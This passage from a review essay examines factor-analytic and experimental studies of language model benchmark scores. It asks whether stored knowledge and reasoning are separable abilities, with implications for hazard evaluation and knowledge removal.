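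Eid and colleagues found a more serious problem when they used the bifactor model to predict school grades from 219 young people's scores on number series, verbal analogies and a paper-folding task. With equal loadings, the model had no unique solution until they assumed that either the general factor or the group factors were unrelated to grades. When they assumed the group factors were unrelated, the general factor correlated at 0.57 with mathematics grades. The three group factors correlated with the same grades at 0.45 to 0.57 when the general factor was assumed to be unrelated instead. Both versions fitted very well. A researcher who asked whether general ability or subject knowledge better predicts a language model's performance on a hazardous task could have the same problem.

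### How principal component analysis differs

Many studies of language models use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. It finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. Kearns shows that keeping the first few components amounts to using B = LF + E with E set to zero. All variance then counts as shared, including variance from quirks of a single benchmark's wording or format.

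In the worked example, the general factor accounts for 64 percent of the variance in each test. The first principal component accounts for 76 percent of the total variance because it also includes some of the knowledge factor and some of the error. Its loadings are 0.83 on the reasoning tests and 0.91 on the knowledge tests, although all four tests have the same loading on the general factor. So when one component explains most of the variance among models in a study, a general factor would probably explain less, and the component may give more weight to whichever kind of test is most strongly correlated.

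### Differences between models and parts of a model

A factor describes how models differ from one another, and it does not have to correspond to any part inside a model. If every model in a sample read English equally well, reading would produce no factor, even though the models need to read to answer any question.

Two separate abilities can also look like one if they always improve together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older generation of models averages 40 on both reasoning and knowledge tests, and a newer generation averages 70 on both. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If an analyst pools equal numbers of models from each generation, the scores correlate at 0.90. Similarly, dynomight points out that adding a group of 80-year-olds to a sample of 20-year-olds would sharply raise the correlations between physical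 tests. Developers tend to improve many things at once from one model to the next, so this is a serious concern for any sample that mixes old and new models.

In people, researchers can directly compare how scores vary across individuals with how they vary across one individual's days. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults do nine tasks testing memory, working memory and comparison speed on about 100 days each. Across people, the scores showed the usual general factor. Across one person's days, it was much weaker, and the pattern varied from person to person. After removing the gradual effects of practice, the researchers used the correlations found across people to predict a person's score on one task from the same day's scores on the others. For almost all the tasks,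 the predictions were no better than guessing the person's own average.

A correlation of 0.64 between reasoning and knowledge describes how the two vary across models, so it can't be used to predict how one model's reasoning will change when its developer removes some of its knowledge. Its reasoning might be unaffected or badly damaged, and either result would be compatible with the correlation. To find out, researchers have to alter a model and test it again.

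Factors also depend on which tests and models the analyst includes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three factors in eight safety benchmarks, one of them largely about refusing requests. A set of mathematics and history tests could not have produced that factor. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense, since companies may release only the models that do well in the companies' internal tests, and the available models change quickly.

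### Why tests correlate at all

Psychologists have argued for a century about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) sets out three explanations: a common cause, overlapping processes and mutual reinforcement. Any of them could produce the 0.64 in the worked example, but they have different implications for whether reasoning can survive the loss of knowledge.

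On the common-cause view, a general factor is a real thing that raises performance on every test, much as warming a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it. Two tests that both load 0.8 on it correlate at 0.64. According to van der Maas and colleagues, the main objection is that researchers have not agreed on what this cause is after a century of work. In a language model, it might be something about training, such as the amount of text or computation. Reasoning and knowledge could then be separate products of the same training, and removing one would not necessarily harm the other. If the cause were instead a mechanism inside the model that every task uses, erasing particular facts should still leave reasoning intact as long as the erasure spared that mechanism.

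The sampling view, which dates to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, explains correlations between test scores without a general ability. Every test draws on many small processes, and any two tests share some of them. If each of two tests depends on 100 independent and equally important processes and they share 64, their scores correlate at 0.64. Critics object that some very narrow tests load heavily on the general factor, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas overlapping processes would suggest broader harm. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure the evidence for these objections is solid, and they think some overlap is inevitable. For language models, this view makes the separability of reasoning and knowledge a matter of degree. A removal method that damaged only processes specific to recalling virology would spare reasoning, but one that damaged the reading of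 technical prose would lower scores on tests of both reasoning and knowledge.

The third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments teaches new words. In the mathematical version by van der Maas and colleagues, each ability grows towards its own limit and gets a boost from the others. With two abilities, each ends up equal to its own limit plus a fixed fraction of the other. If the limits are unrelated and vary equally, a fraction of about 0.36 makes the final abilities correlate at 0.64. The researchers proved that, when all the boosts are equal, this model implies the same pattern of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so factor analysis of scores from a single occasion cannot distinguish the two models.

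Following people over time can help distinguish these explanations. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart on average. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism, in which each ability helps the other grow, accounted for these changes better than either a general factor or Cattell's investment hypothesis, in which fluid ability helps crystallized ability grow but not the reverse. Van der Maas and colleagues think all three explanations probably play a part in people.

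If mutualism holds for language models, unlearning could leave intact any reasoning skill that the removed knowledge helped to build, because the skill developed before the knowledge was removed. A model trained on filtered data may never develop that skill. Two models with the same low score on a knowledge test could therefore differ in how well they reason about the missing subject when given text about it.

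## What factor analyses of language models have found

Researchers have analysed the benchmark scores of samples ranging from a few dozen to more than 4,000 language models, and have consistently found that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Some have also found a narrower factor for knowledge or reading. None has found a factor that clearly measures how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. They disagree about whether the broad factor behind this correlation across benchmarks is an ability or a side effect of how developers scale their models up.

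### Early studies, 2023 and 2024

The earliest studies used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are only of historical interest. But later researchers have reused their methods, disputed their conclusions, and run into many of the same problems.

Burnell and colleagues took their 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. Their 29 models had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters (weights), and the newest dated from January 2023. The researchers found three factors that together explained 82 percent of the variance, and named them comprehension (tasks such as summarising news articles), language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning (mathematics problems and abstract pattern matching). Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51.

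Burnell and colleagues found no separate factor for knowledge. WikiFact, which tests factual recall, loaded on comprehension at 0.82, close to the 0.91 for a task that asks for a summary of a supplied BBC article. One factor therefore covered both recalling facts from the weights and using text in the prompt, the distinction that matters most when developers remove knowledge. HELM has closed-book and open-book versions of the NaturalQuestions question set, but they considered the two very similar and kept only the open-book version because they had too few models to analyse many tasks.

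TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers had classed it as a knowledge test, but it had a loading of 1.03 on reasoning (loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate). They suggest that a model has to reason about the answer instead of relying on a stored falsehood. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the loading.

The fit was poor, with a score of 0.70 on an index where 0.95 is usually considered good. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, grouped the tasks similarly. However, the reasoning factor depends heavily on two models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, the next model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models scored below zero. The factor mostly reflects what set those two models apart from the rest, which may have been reasoning or something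 else about how OpenAI trained them.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They followed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme and expected a general factor above four narrower abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They chose three tests for each ability.

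The planned model failed because the software estimated a negative variance, which is impossible, for two of the four abilities. Ilić and Gignac then tried models with one and two factors, which also failed, and settled on a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor for knowledge and reading combined. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. The average loading was 0.81 on the general factor and 0.50 on the group factor. This model fitted well, but the researchers designed it after seeing the data and added three links between pairs of similar tests, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a good fit of the planned model would have been.

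The correlations show why no fluid factor appeared. One of the three fluid tests was HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In one question, a woman with a bucket is outside with a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the right answer is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid tests, which were sets of mathematics problems, but at 0.95 with a reading test and at 0.83 to 0.86 with the three knowledge tests. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of their tests measured fluid ability well, so the absence of a fluid factor is weak evidence about whether language models have fluid ability.

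The general factor in this study is also weighted towards mathematics. The group factor covered the knowledge and reading tests, so five mathematics tests and HellaSwag loaded only on the general factor and therefore define it. A test of algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96. An analyst who gave the mathematics tests a group factor instead might have found a general factor closer to knowledge.

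Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, wanted to predict how well a large model would score before anyone trained it. They worked with families of models, such as Llama 3, whose members differ mainly in size. Each benchmark score in their model depends on a few hidden skills, and each skill depends on the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training text:

skill = family constant + a × log(parameters) + b × log(tokens) + c × log(parameters) × log(tokens)

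The constant accounts for other differences between model families, such as data quality. The last term allows extra text to help large models either more or less than small ones. Benchmarks load on skills as they do in factor analysis, and the researchers rotated the loadings.

Three skills gave the best predictions on the 12 benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, and acknowledge that the names are subjective. Reasoning covered mathematics, logic puzzles and difficult science questions. Knowledge covered HellaSwag, school science questions and Winogrande, in which a model works out what a word in a sentence refers to. Instruction following was almost entirely IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys rules such as using a certain keyword a given number of times. When they allowed four skills, the interpretation of instruction following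 no longer held.

### One factor or eight

Two newer studies seem to contradict each other. *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. That factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

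Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The 10 benchmarks are standard measures of how capable a model is, and each had scores for more than 100 models. The 44 tasks also include judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic comments and summarising long documents. A weaker model may do as well as a strong one on these.

The methods also differed. The 156-model study used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used the Kaiser criterion, which tends to keep too many factors, together with a rule that the factors should explain 85 percent of the variance. It also treated its eight factors as uncorrelated, so any ability common to all the tasks had to be spread across them. The factors changed little when the researchers left out a random 30 percent of the models. That makes them unlikely to be noise, but it doesn't rule out a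 general ability behind them.

The loadings do not separate knowledge from reasoning as cleanly as the labels of two of the eight factors, domain question answering and graduate-level reasoning, suggest. The domain question answering factor includes medical exam questions, but its highest loading is for BoolQ, which Burnell and colleagues classed as comprehension. The graduate-level reasoning factor includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a loading of 0.68. A test built from artificial reasoning problems loads on it at only 0.42, the same as TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. Two language models proposed the factor names from short descriptions of the tasks with the highest loadings, so the names reflect what those tasks seem to require more than how a model does them.

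### One benchmark under several labels

These studies often labeled the same benchmark differently. In the table, Ilić and Gignac's labels are the ones they assigned in advance, and the other studies' labels come from the factor on which the benchmark loaded.

| Benchmark | Burnell and colleagues | Ilić and Gignac | Maia Polo and colleagues | *From Benchmarks to Skills* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | Comprehension | Fluid reasoning | Knowledge | General language understanding |
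| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Reasoning, and partly comprehension | Split across all four planned abilities | Reasoning | Entailment and bias |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | Reasoning | Fluid reasoning | Reasoning | Domain question answering, and partly precision |

HellaSwag is the clearest case of a benchmark that studies classify differently. Ilić and Gignac counted it as fluid reasoning because a model has to predict what will happen next. Maia Polo and colleagues counted it as knowledge because a model has to know how everyday scenes usually go. Burnell and colleagues mark it as domain knowledge in their list of tasks but call it commonsense reasoning in their discussion. A reader who saw only the labels might conclude that Maia Polo and colleagues had found the knowledge factor and that Ilić and Gignac had tested fluid ability, when both were partly measuring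 how well models choose endings for descriptions of everyday scenes.

In Ilić and Gignac's data, HellaSwag correlated much more strongly with the knowledge and reading tests than with mathematics, which supports calling it a knowledge test. But the knowledge it tests is familiarity with ordinary life. Nobody would try to remove that from a model, and it may not behave like specialised knowledge of virology.

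MMLU matters more for hazard evaluation because WMDP and similar tests of proxy knowledge also use multiple-choice questions, many of which require specialist facts. Ilić and Gignac built all three of their subject-knowledge tests from MMLU questions, but in Maia Polo and colleagues' analysis, MMLU loads on reasoning. A multiple-choice question in medical genetics requires some facts and often some inference, and a factor analysis of total scores can't show how a model reached its answers.

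### Whether larger models know more

The two 2024 studies also seem to disagree about how knowledge depends on model size. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters had a correlation of 0.54 with its general factor score, but only 0.11 with its score on the knowledge and reading factor. Scores on that factor rose until models reached about 15 billion parameters, then levelled off. Maia Polo and colleagues found that knowledge depended strongly on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, more than the other skills did, while reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters. The older results of Burnell and colleagues are closer to those of Maia Polo and colleagues, since size had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension, which included factual recall, and 0.51 with reasoning.

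Most of the conflict comes from the studies' different definitions of knowledge. In a bifactor model, the group factor is what the knowledge and reading tests still share after the analyst removes the general factor. If larger models are better at everything, the general factor includes that improvement, even the part that is in knowledge. A test with the average loadings in Ilić and Gignac's study would correlate with size at roughly 0.81 × 0.54 + 0.50 × 0.11 = 0.49, if nothing specific to that test depends on size. So larger models could have much more knowledge even though the "knowledge factor" hardly changes. Maia Polo and colleagues did not include a general factor, so the whole effect of size appeared in the skills they estimated.

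The type of correlation also explains part of the gap. Ilić and Gignac's figure of 0.11 measures how well a straight line fits the data, and a straight line fits poorly when the relationship rises steeply and then flattens. When they compared only the rank order of the models, the correlation was 0.42 for the knowledge and reading factor and 0.62 for the general factor. They also lacked data on the amount of training text for each model. If knowledge depends on text as strongly as Maia Polo and colleagues found, a small model trained on a lot of text could store as much knowledge as a much larger one trained on little, which would weaken any link with size alone.

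### Whether the general factor is only size

Anything that makes models better at many tasks at once could produce a general factor. Model size is the obvious candidate, and Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is a proxy for it. Kearns's thesis uses 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and tracking objects as people swap them.

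Kearns first fitted an ordinary factor model. Its largest factor accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance, and the next largest for 16 percent. The number of parameters explained 47 percent of the differences between models on the largest factor. Kearns then let each factor depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and replaced the straight-line relation between factors and scores with an S-shaped one, called a logistic link. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance, so no single factor dominated. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

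The logistic link is needed because scores have a floor, set by guessing, and a ceiling of 100 percent. Kearns therefore transformed each score before the analysis, in essence as

log((score − guessing rate) / (1 − score))

With a guessing rate of 0.2, an improvement from 60 to 70 percent raises the transformed score by about 0.5, while an improvement from 89 to 99 percent raises it by about 2.5. Both are gains of 10 percentage points, but the second removes ten of every eleven remaining errors.

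Kearns also fitted a model with the logistic link but without size. Its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent of the shared variance, almost exactly the same as in the full model, so the logistic link alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. Adding size had mixed effects on fit. RMSEA, an index of misfit, was 0.088 for the ordinary model, 0.062 with only the link, and 0.068 with both changes, but adding size improved two other measures that weigh fit against complexity.

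There are other reasons to think the general factor may be real. Kearns's factors were free to correlate with one another, and correlated factors can always have a general factor above them, as in Carroll's layers. Model size also leaves much of the correlation between tasks unexplained. The average correlation was 0.64 before any correction for size, and still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores that size predicted for each model.

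Kearns tested the new model by predicting how language models would score on a task left out of the analysis. The new model's average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, and it did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from a single task about working out when someone could have visited a place.

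The sample of 4,395 models is also less varied than it might appear. The models come from only 64 architectures, and many of the models people upload to such leaderboards are adjusted copies of others. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 percent of their models for this reason, while Kearns dropped only those with missing results.

Scale could still explain the correlations in scores, because developers usually increase the amount and quality of training text along with the number of parameters. Burnell and colleagues couldn't test the effect of training text because their models had all been trained on similar amounts. The correlation of 0.48 that remains in Kearns's data might therefore come from better data and training methods, which would raise scores on many tasks even if no single ability connected them. BIG-Bench Hard also contains few tests of factual recall, so these results are weak evidence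 about whether knowledge would separate from reasoning.

### The deep and contingent readings

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives two possible explanations for a dominant dimension in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that developers have to improve separately. Developers improve them all because customers want models that are good at many things, so the scores still rise together and would look much the same as in a deep world.

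The distinction matters when removing knowledge from a model. A model trained without virology texts might lack only the facts in a deep world, but in a contingent one it could also reason less well about virology.

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The largest component explained about half the variance and gave similar weights to graduate-level science, programming, mathematics competitions and games. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics problems. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

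Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for a contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. But many models had no score on many benchmarks, and the analysis filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. That tends to make similar models look more alike, which could make both the general component and the resemblance among Claude models appear stronger.

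As a better test, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. The ARC-AGI-3 games came close. Leading systems at first scored near zero, which fit a contingent world, though the test setup caused much of that failure. The almost perfect scores six months later could reflect a general ability, work aimed at that kind of task, or both.

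### Whether the general factor is breaking up

If reasoning and recall are separate, a change in training that mainly improves reasoning should weaken the correlation between them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this weakening in models released between 2019 and 2025. Across 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Krakauer then divided a partly different set of models into four periods and, within each, analysed scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

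| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began when developers released the first reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that a second factor then emerged, separating "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". The reasoning models did especially well on MATH and GPQA, while models that had improved through scale did well on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The second factor would be close to a split between reasoning and stored knowledge, caused by a known change in training.

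The evidence for this is thin, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. The last period contains only four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent directions. Even if the scores were random, the largest component would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually more. The fall from 92 to 64 percent could also be a ceiling effect. By 2025 the best models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks, and small differences near the maximum score are mostly noise, which lowers correlations. Krakauer notes elsewhere in the paper that such a benchmark is useless for factor analysis.

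The labels are doubtful too. GPQA was not among the four benchmarks in the analysis by period, and GSM8K is grouped under "recall" but consists of multi-step arithmetic problems. In the larger analysis of 19 models, the second component separated MATH and GPQA from GSM8K and HumanEval, but MMLU, the main test of knowledge, had almost no weight on it. Since MATH and GPQA are the harder benchmarks, that component may separate hard problems from easy ones.

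### The search for a fluid factor

A convincing fluid factor would need several tests of unfamiliar problems that correlate with one another more strongly than with tests of knowledge. No study has shown this yet. The reasoning factors that researchers have found consist largely of mathematics and science questions, for which a model can learn standard methods in training. The reasoning skill that Maia Polo and colleagues identified includes MMLU and GPQA, which also require a lot of specialist knowledge. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor had a loading of 0.83 for spotting toxic comments, but only 0.46 for questions from the American law school admission test, which they had classed as a measure of fluid reasoning.

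The best hint that models have a fluid ability comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Alongside its factor analysis, the study tested ten models on a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, which asks the solver to complete a grid of shapes and which psychologists regard as a classic test of fluid ability. Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.87 with scores on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, but at only 0.09 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. This is roughly what one would expect if models had a fluid ability that ordinary benchmarks miss.

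However, only six of the models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.99. The picture version also tests vision. Models did better when the researchers presented such puzzles as text, whereas people did worse, so the low correlation with the standard benchmarks may reflect the models' weak vision. Some models also did better on the multiple-choice text puzzles when the researchers switched off their written reasoning, which is odd for a test meant to measure reasoning. The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are well behind those of late 2026.

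A knowledge factor has more support, since Ilić and Gignac found one even after accounting for a strong general factor. But their factor combines knowledge with reading, as does Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor. To separate the two, researchers would have to give many models the same questions with and without the relevant text. If scores with the text formed one factor and scores without it another, that would show that models can differ in what they know without differing equally in how well they use the text they are given.

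## Experiments that separate knowledge from reasoning inside a model

Researchers also run experiments that change one thing about a model or its task and keep the rest the same, because correlations between models can't show what happens when one model loses some of its knowledge. They have replaced the facts in the questions, switched written reasoning on and off, and edited the weights. If recall falls after such a change and reasoning does not, the change must have caused the difference.

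A single result of this kind is not enough to show that knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities, because recall could be more fragile than reasoning even if both rely on the same weights. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one brain injury harms one ability and spares another, while a different injury does the reverse. A difference in fragility can't explain both results. In a language model, the equivalent would be one change that harms knowledge and spares reasoning, and another that does the reverse.

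Hazard evaluation also needs to separate everything a model has learned about a specialist field, including its procedures, from the ability to work with that material once someone supplies it. An experiment can convincingly separate "knowledge" from "reasoning" but define the two differently.

### Replacing the facts

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 6,290 encyclopedia-style pages. Each page has one version with real names and another with invented names of the same kind. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences and the links between pages are otherwise identical. Remembering facts about real people and places doesn't help a model in the invented world, so the difference between its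 scores on the two versions, which the paper calls the knowledge advantage, measures how much that memory contributes.

Six models did two tasks. The first has 1,200 pairs of questions that combine two to four facts from different pages, such as who the actor Ryan Reynolds's birth city is named after. Answers are scored from 0 to 100 by how closely their words match the correct answer. With no pages to read, the models scored about 20 on questions about the real world and close to 0 on questions about the invented one. The second task has 1,000 pairs of pages, and the model must click links to get from one page to the other in at most 30 steps. It is scored by the percentage of attempts that succeed.

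| Task and help given | Knowledge advantage, GPT-5-mini | Knowledge advantage, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, no text | About 20 | About 20 |
| Questions, one search before answering | About 24 | About 21 |
| Questions, searches alternating with reasoning | About 15 | About 10 |
| Questions, all relevant pages supplied | None, or reversed | None, or reversed |
| Navigation, links only | About 30 | About 20 |
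| Navigation, links and page text | About 21 | About 13 |

A single search helped in both worlds, but more in the real one. The search tool, which itself used a language model, found the relevant pages less often when the names were unfamiliar. When the researchers supplied all the relevant pages, plus enough irrelevant ones to make ten, the models did at least as well in the invented world as in the real one, because they had no stored facts about it to distract them from the text. For these questions, the remaining disadvantage in the invented world came mostly from finding the text, not from reasoning about it.

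In the navigation task, a gap remained even when the models could read the pages, because stored facts provide shortcuts. While searching for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model wrote that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When the models saw only links, GPT-5-mini introduced at least one such outside name in 48 percent of its steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60 percent. When they could also read the page text, these figures fell to 35 and 15 percent, respectively.

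*SynthWorlds* disguises only facts about named things, which limits its use for hazard evaluation. A model in the invented world can still use what it learned about universities, arithmetic and physical laws. Hazardous knowledge is largely of this general kind, because it concerns how materials behave and how to carry out procedures. Giving a microbe an invented name would not remove a model's knowledge of microbiology. The experiment shows that models can reason about a text without remembering the particular people and places in it, which is easier than reasoning about a text without knowing its basic concepts.

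### Switching written reasoning on and off

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, kept the facts the same and changed how the model answered. They assume that a model first retrieves an answer from memory and then adjusts it by reasoning. In the fast condition, the model had to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. In the slow condition, it reasoned at length first. Accuracy in the fast condition counts as knowledge, and the improvement in the slow condition counts as reasoning:

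reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy = errors corrected − right answers spoiled

Qwen 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 53.9 percent on MMLU in the fast condition and 50.0 percent in the slow one. Reasoning changed 13.8 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 17.7 percent from right to wrong.

The average gain across 15 models was 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but only 0.5 in biology and medicine. Average scores fell by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning cannot make up for missing facts and may add errors.

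Virology is the MMLU subject closest to hazard evaluation. Llama 70B scored 52 percent on it in the fast condition and 54 percent in the slow one, although it scored above 90 percent on medical genetics and school biology. The largest Qwen and Gemma models also scored between 46 and 54 percent on virology. Because such strong models all had similarly low scores, the questions or their answer key may be at fault, so these results provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps in virology.

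Larger models gained much more in knowledge than in reasoning, which agrees with Maia Polo and colleagues' finding that size strongly affects knowledge. Fast accuracy was 46.0 points higher for Llama 70B than for Llama 1B, while the reasoning gain was only 1.2 points higher. (The paper's abstract and figures agree on this, but its conclusion states the opposite.) When models reasoned, the main benefit of size was that they abandoned fewer right answers. Llama 1B abandoned 52.6 percent of its right answers after reasoning, and Llama 70B only 7.2 percent. The share of errors they corrected differed less, at 29.4 and 38.1 percent. Training had a larger effect on error correction. QwQ 32B, which its developers trained to reason, corrected 54.6 percent of its errors, against 33.9 percent for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

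Yang and colleagues also compared the internal activity of two models in the fast and slow conditions. Activity was similar in the lower layers, which process the input first, and diverged in the higher ones. They infer that models retrieve knowledge in the lower layers and reason in the higher ones. But they did not disable any layers to see which ability got worse. The higher layers also prepare the next token, so their activity would differ between a model about to write one letter and one about to write a paragraph, wherever the model stores its knowledge.

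The assumption that a fast answer uses only knowledge is also doubtful. Llama 70B correctly answered 78 percent of elementary mathematics questions without writing any steps, and it is unlikely to have memorised most of those answers. The model does some reasoning before it writes anything, so accuracy on fast answers does not measure only what a removal method would remove.

### Tracing the two kinds of task

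A larger study reached a similar result with different tests. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with between 2 billion and about 30 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They labelled eight benchmarks as mostly knowledge and 16 as mostly reasoning, based on how much a model has to transform information to reach the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the reasoning scores of 14 models, and the median change was 3.6 points (p = 0.008). It raised the knowledge scores of nine models, and the median change was 0.1 points, which could easily be chance.

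The researchers then examined three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters just before they answered. They trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the classifier's accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B was 69 points higher than always choosing the most common letter. On a logic benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, it was only 18 and 11 points higher, and for the other two models it was barely higher. One would expect this if a model has usually retrieved a fact by the end of the question but has not yet worked out a calculation.

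The share of near-zero activations in the lower layers also varied from benchmark to benchmark, but much of that pattern changed when Wang and colleagues added the word "Answer:" to the end of every question. The share did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks before or after the change. Since prompt wording can affect activations in this way, the layer results from the fast and slow conditions may also reflect the different instructions in the two prompts. Wang and colleagues describe their internal results as associations because they did not alter any part of the models.

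In one test, researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which became the right answer. Accuracy fell by a median of 35 points across six models, on both mathematics and science questions. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only about one point. The models were evidently relying on seeing the right answer in the list, and a person seeking help with a real task would not have such a list.

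Labeling whole benchmarks as tests of knowledge or reasoning is too coarse for hazard evaluation. Wang and colleagues count GPQA as a reasoning benchmark, though they acknowledge that it requires substantial specialist knowledge. Single questions in a test of hazardous biology would also require both, and an average over the whole benchmark can't show which one a model lacked.

### Reasoning as a way to recall facts

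Reasoning can improve recall when a model has to produce the answer itself. It seemed to do little in the knowledge tests described so far, but most of those are multiple-choice. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that let a user turn written reasoning on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. The models answered two sets of questions, most of which required a single fact, such as the year in which the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per question and counted a success if any attempt was right. Reasoning improved recall in every model on both sets, and on one set it nearly doubled the success rate of Qwen3-32B.

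Part of this benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a single attempt still rose, from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model must have been using the extra computation that comes with each token. Turning reasoning off removes this computation too, which complicates comparisons between answers with and without reasoning.

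The model also recalled related facts while reasoning, which helped it answer. Without reasoning, it gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned reasoning off and supplied the facts it had listed, leaving out the statement that gave the answer, and the model again answered correctly. Across all the questions, supplying such lists recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. False facts in the reasoning made correct answers less likely. On one set of questions, 41 percent of answers were right when every fact was true, against 26 percent when at least one was false. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap.

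Reasoning can only recover facts that the weights contain, and the weights of leading models seem to contain far more than the models readily produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reversed question asks which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33 percent. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

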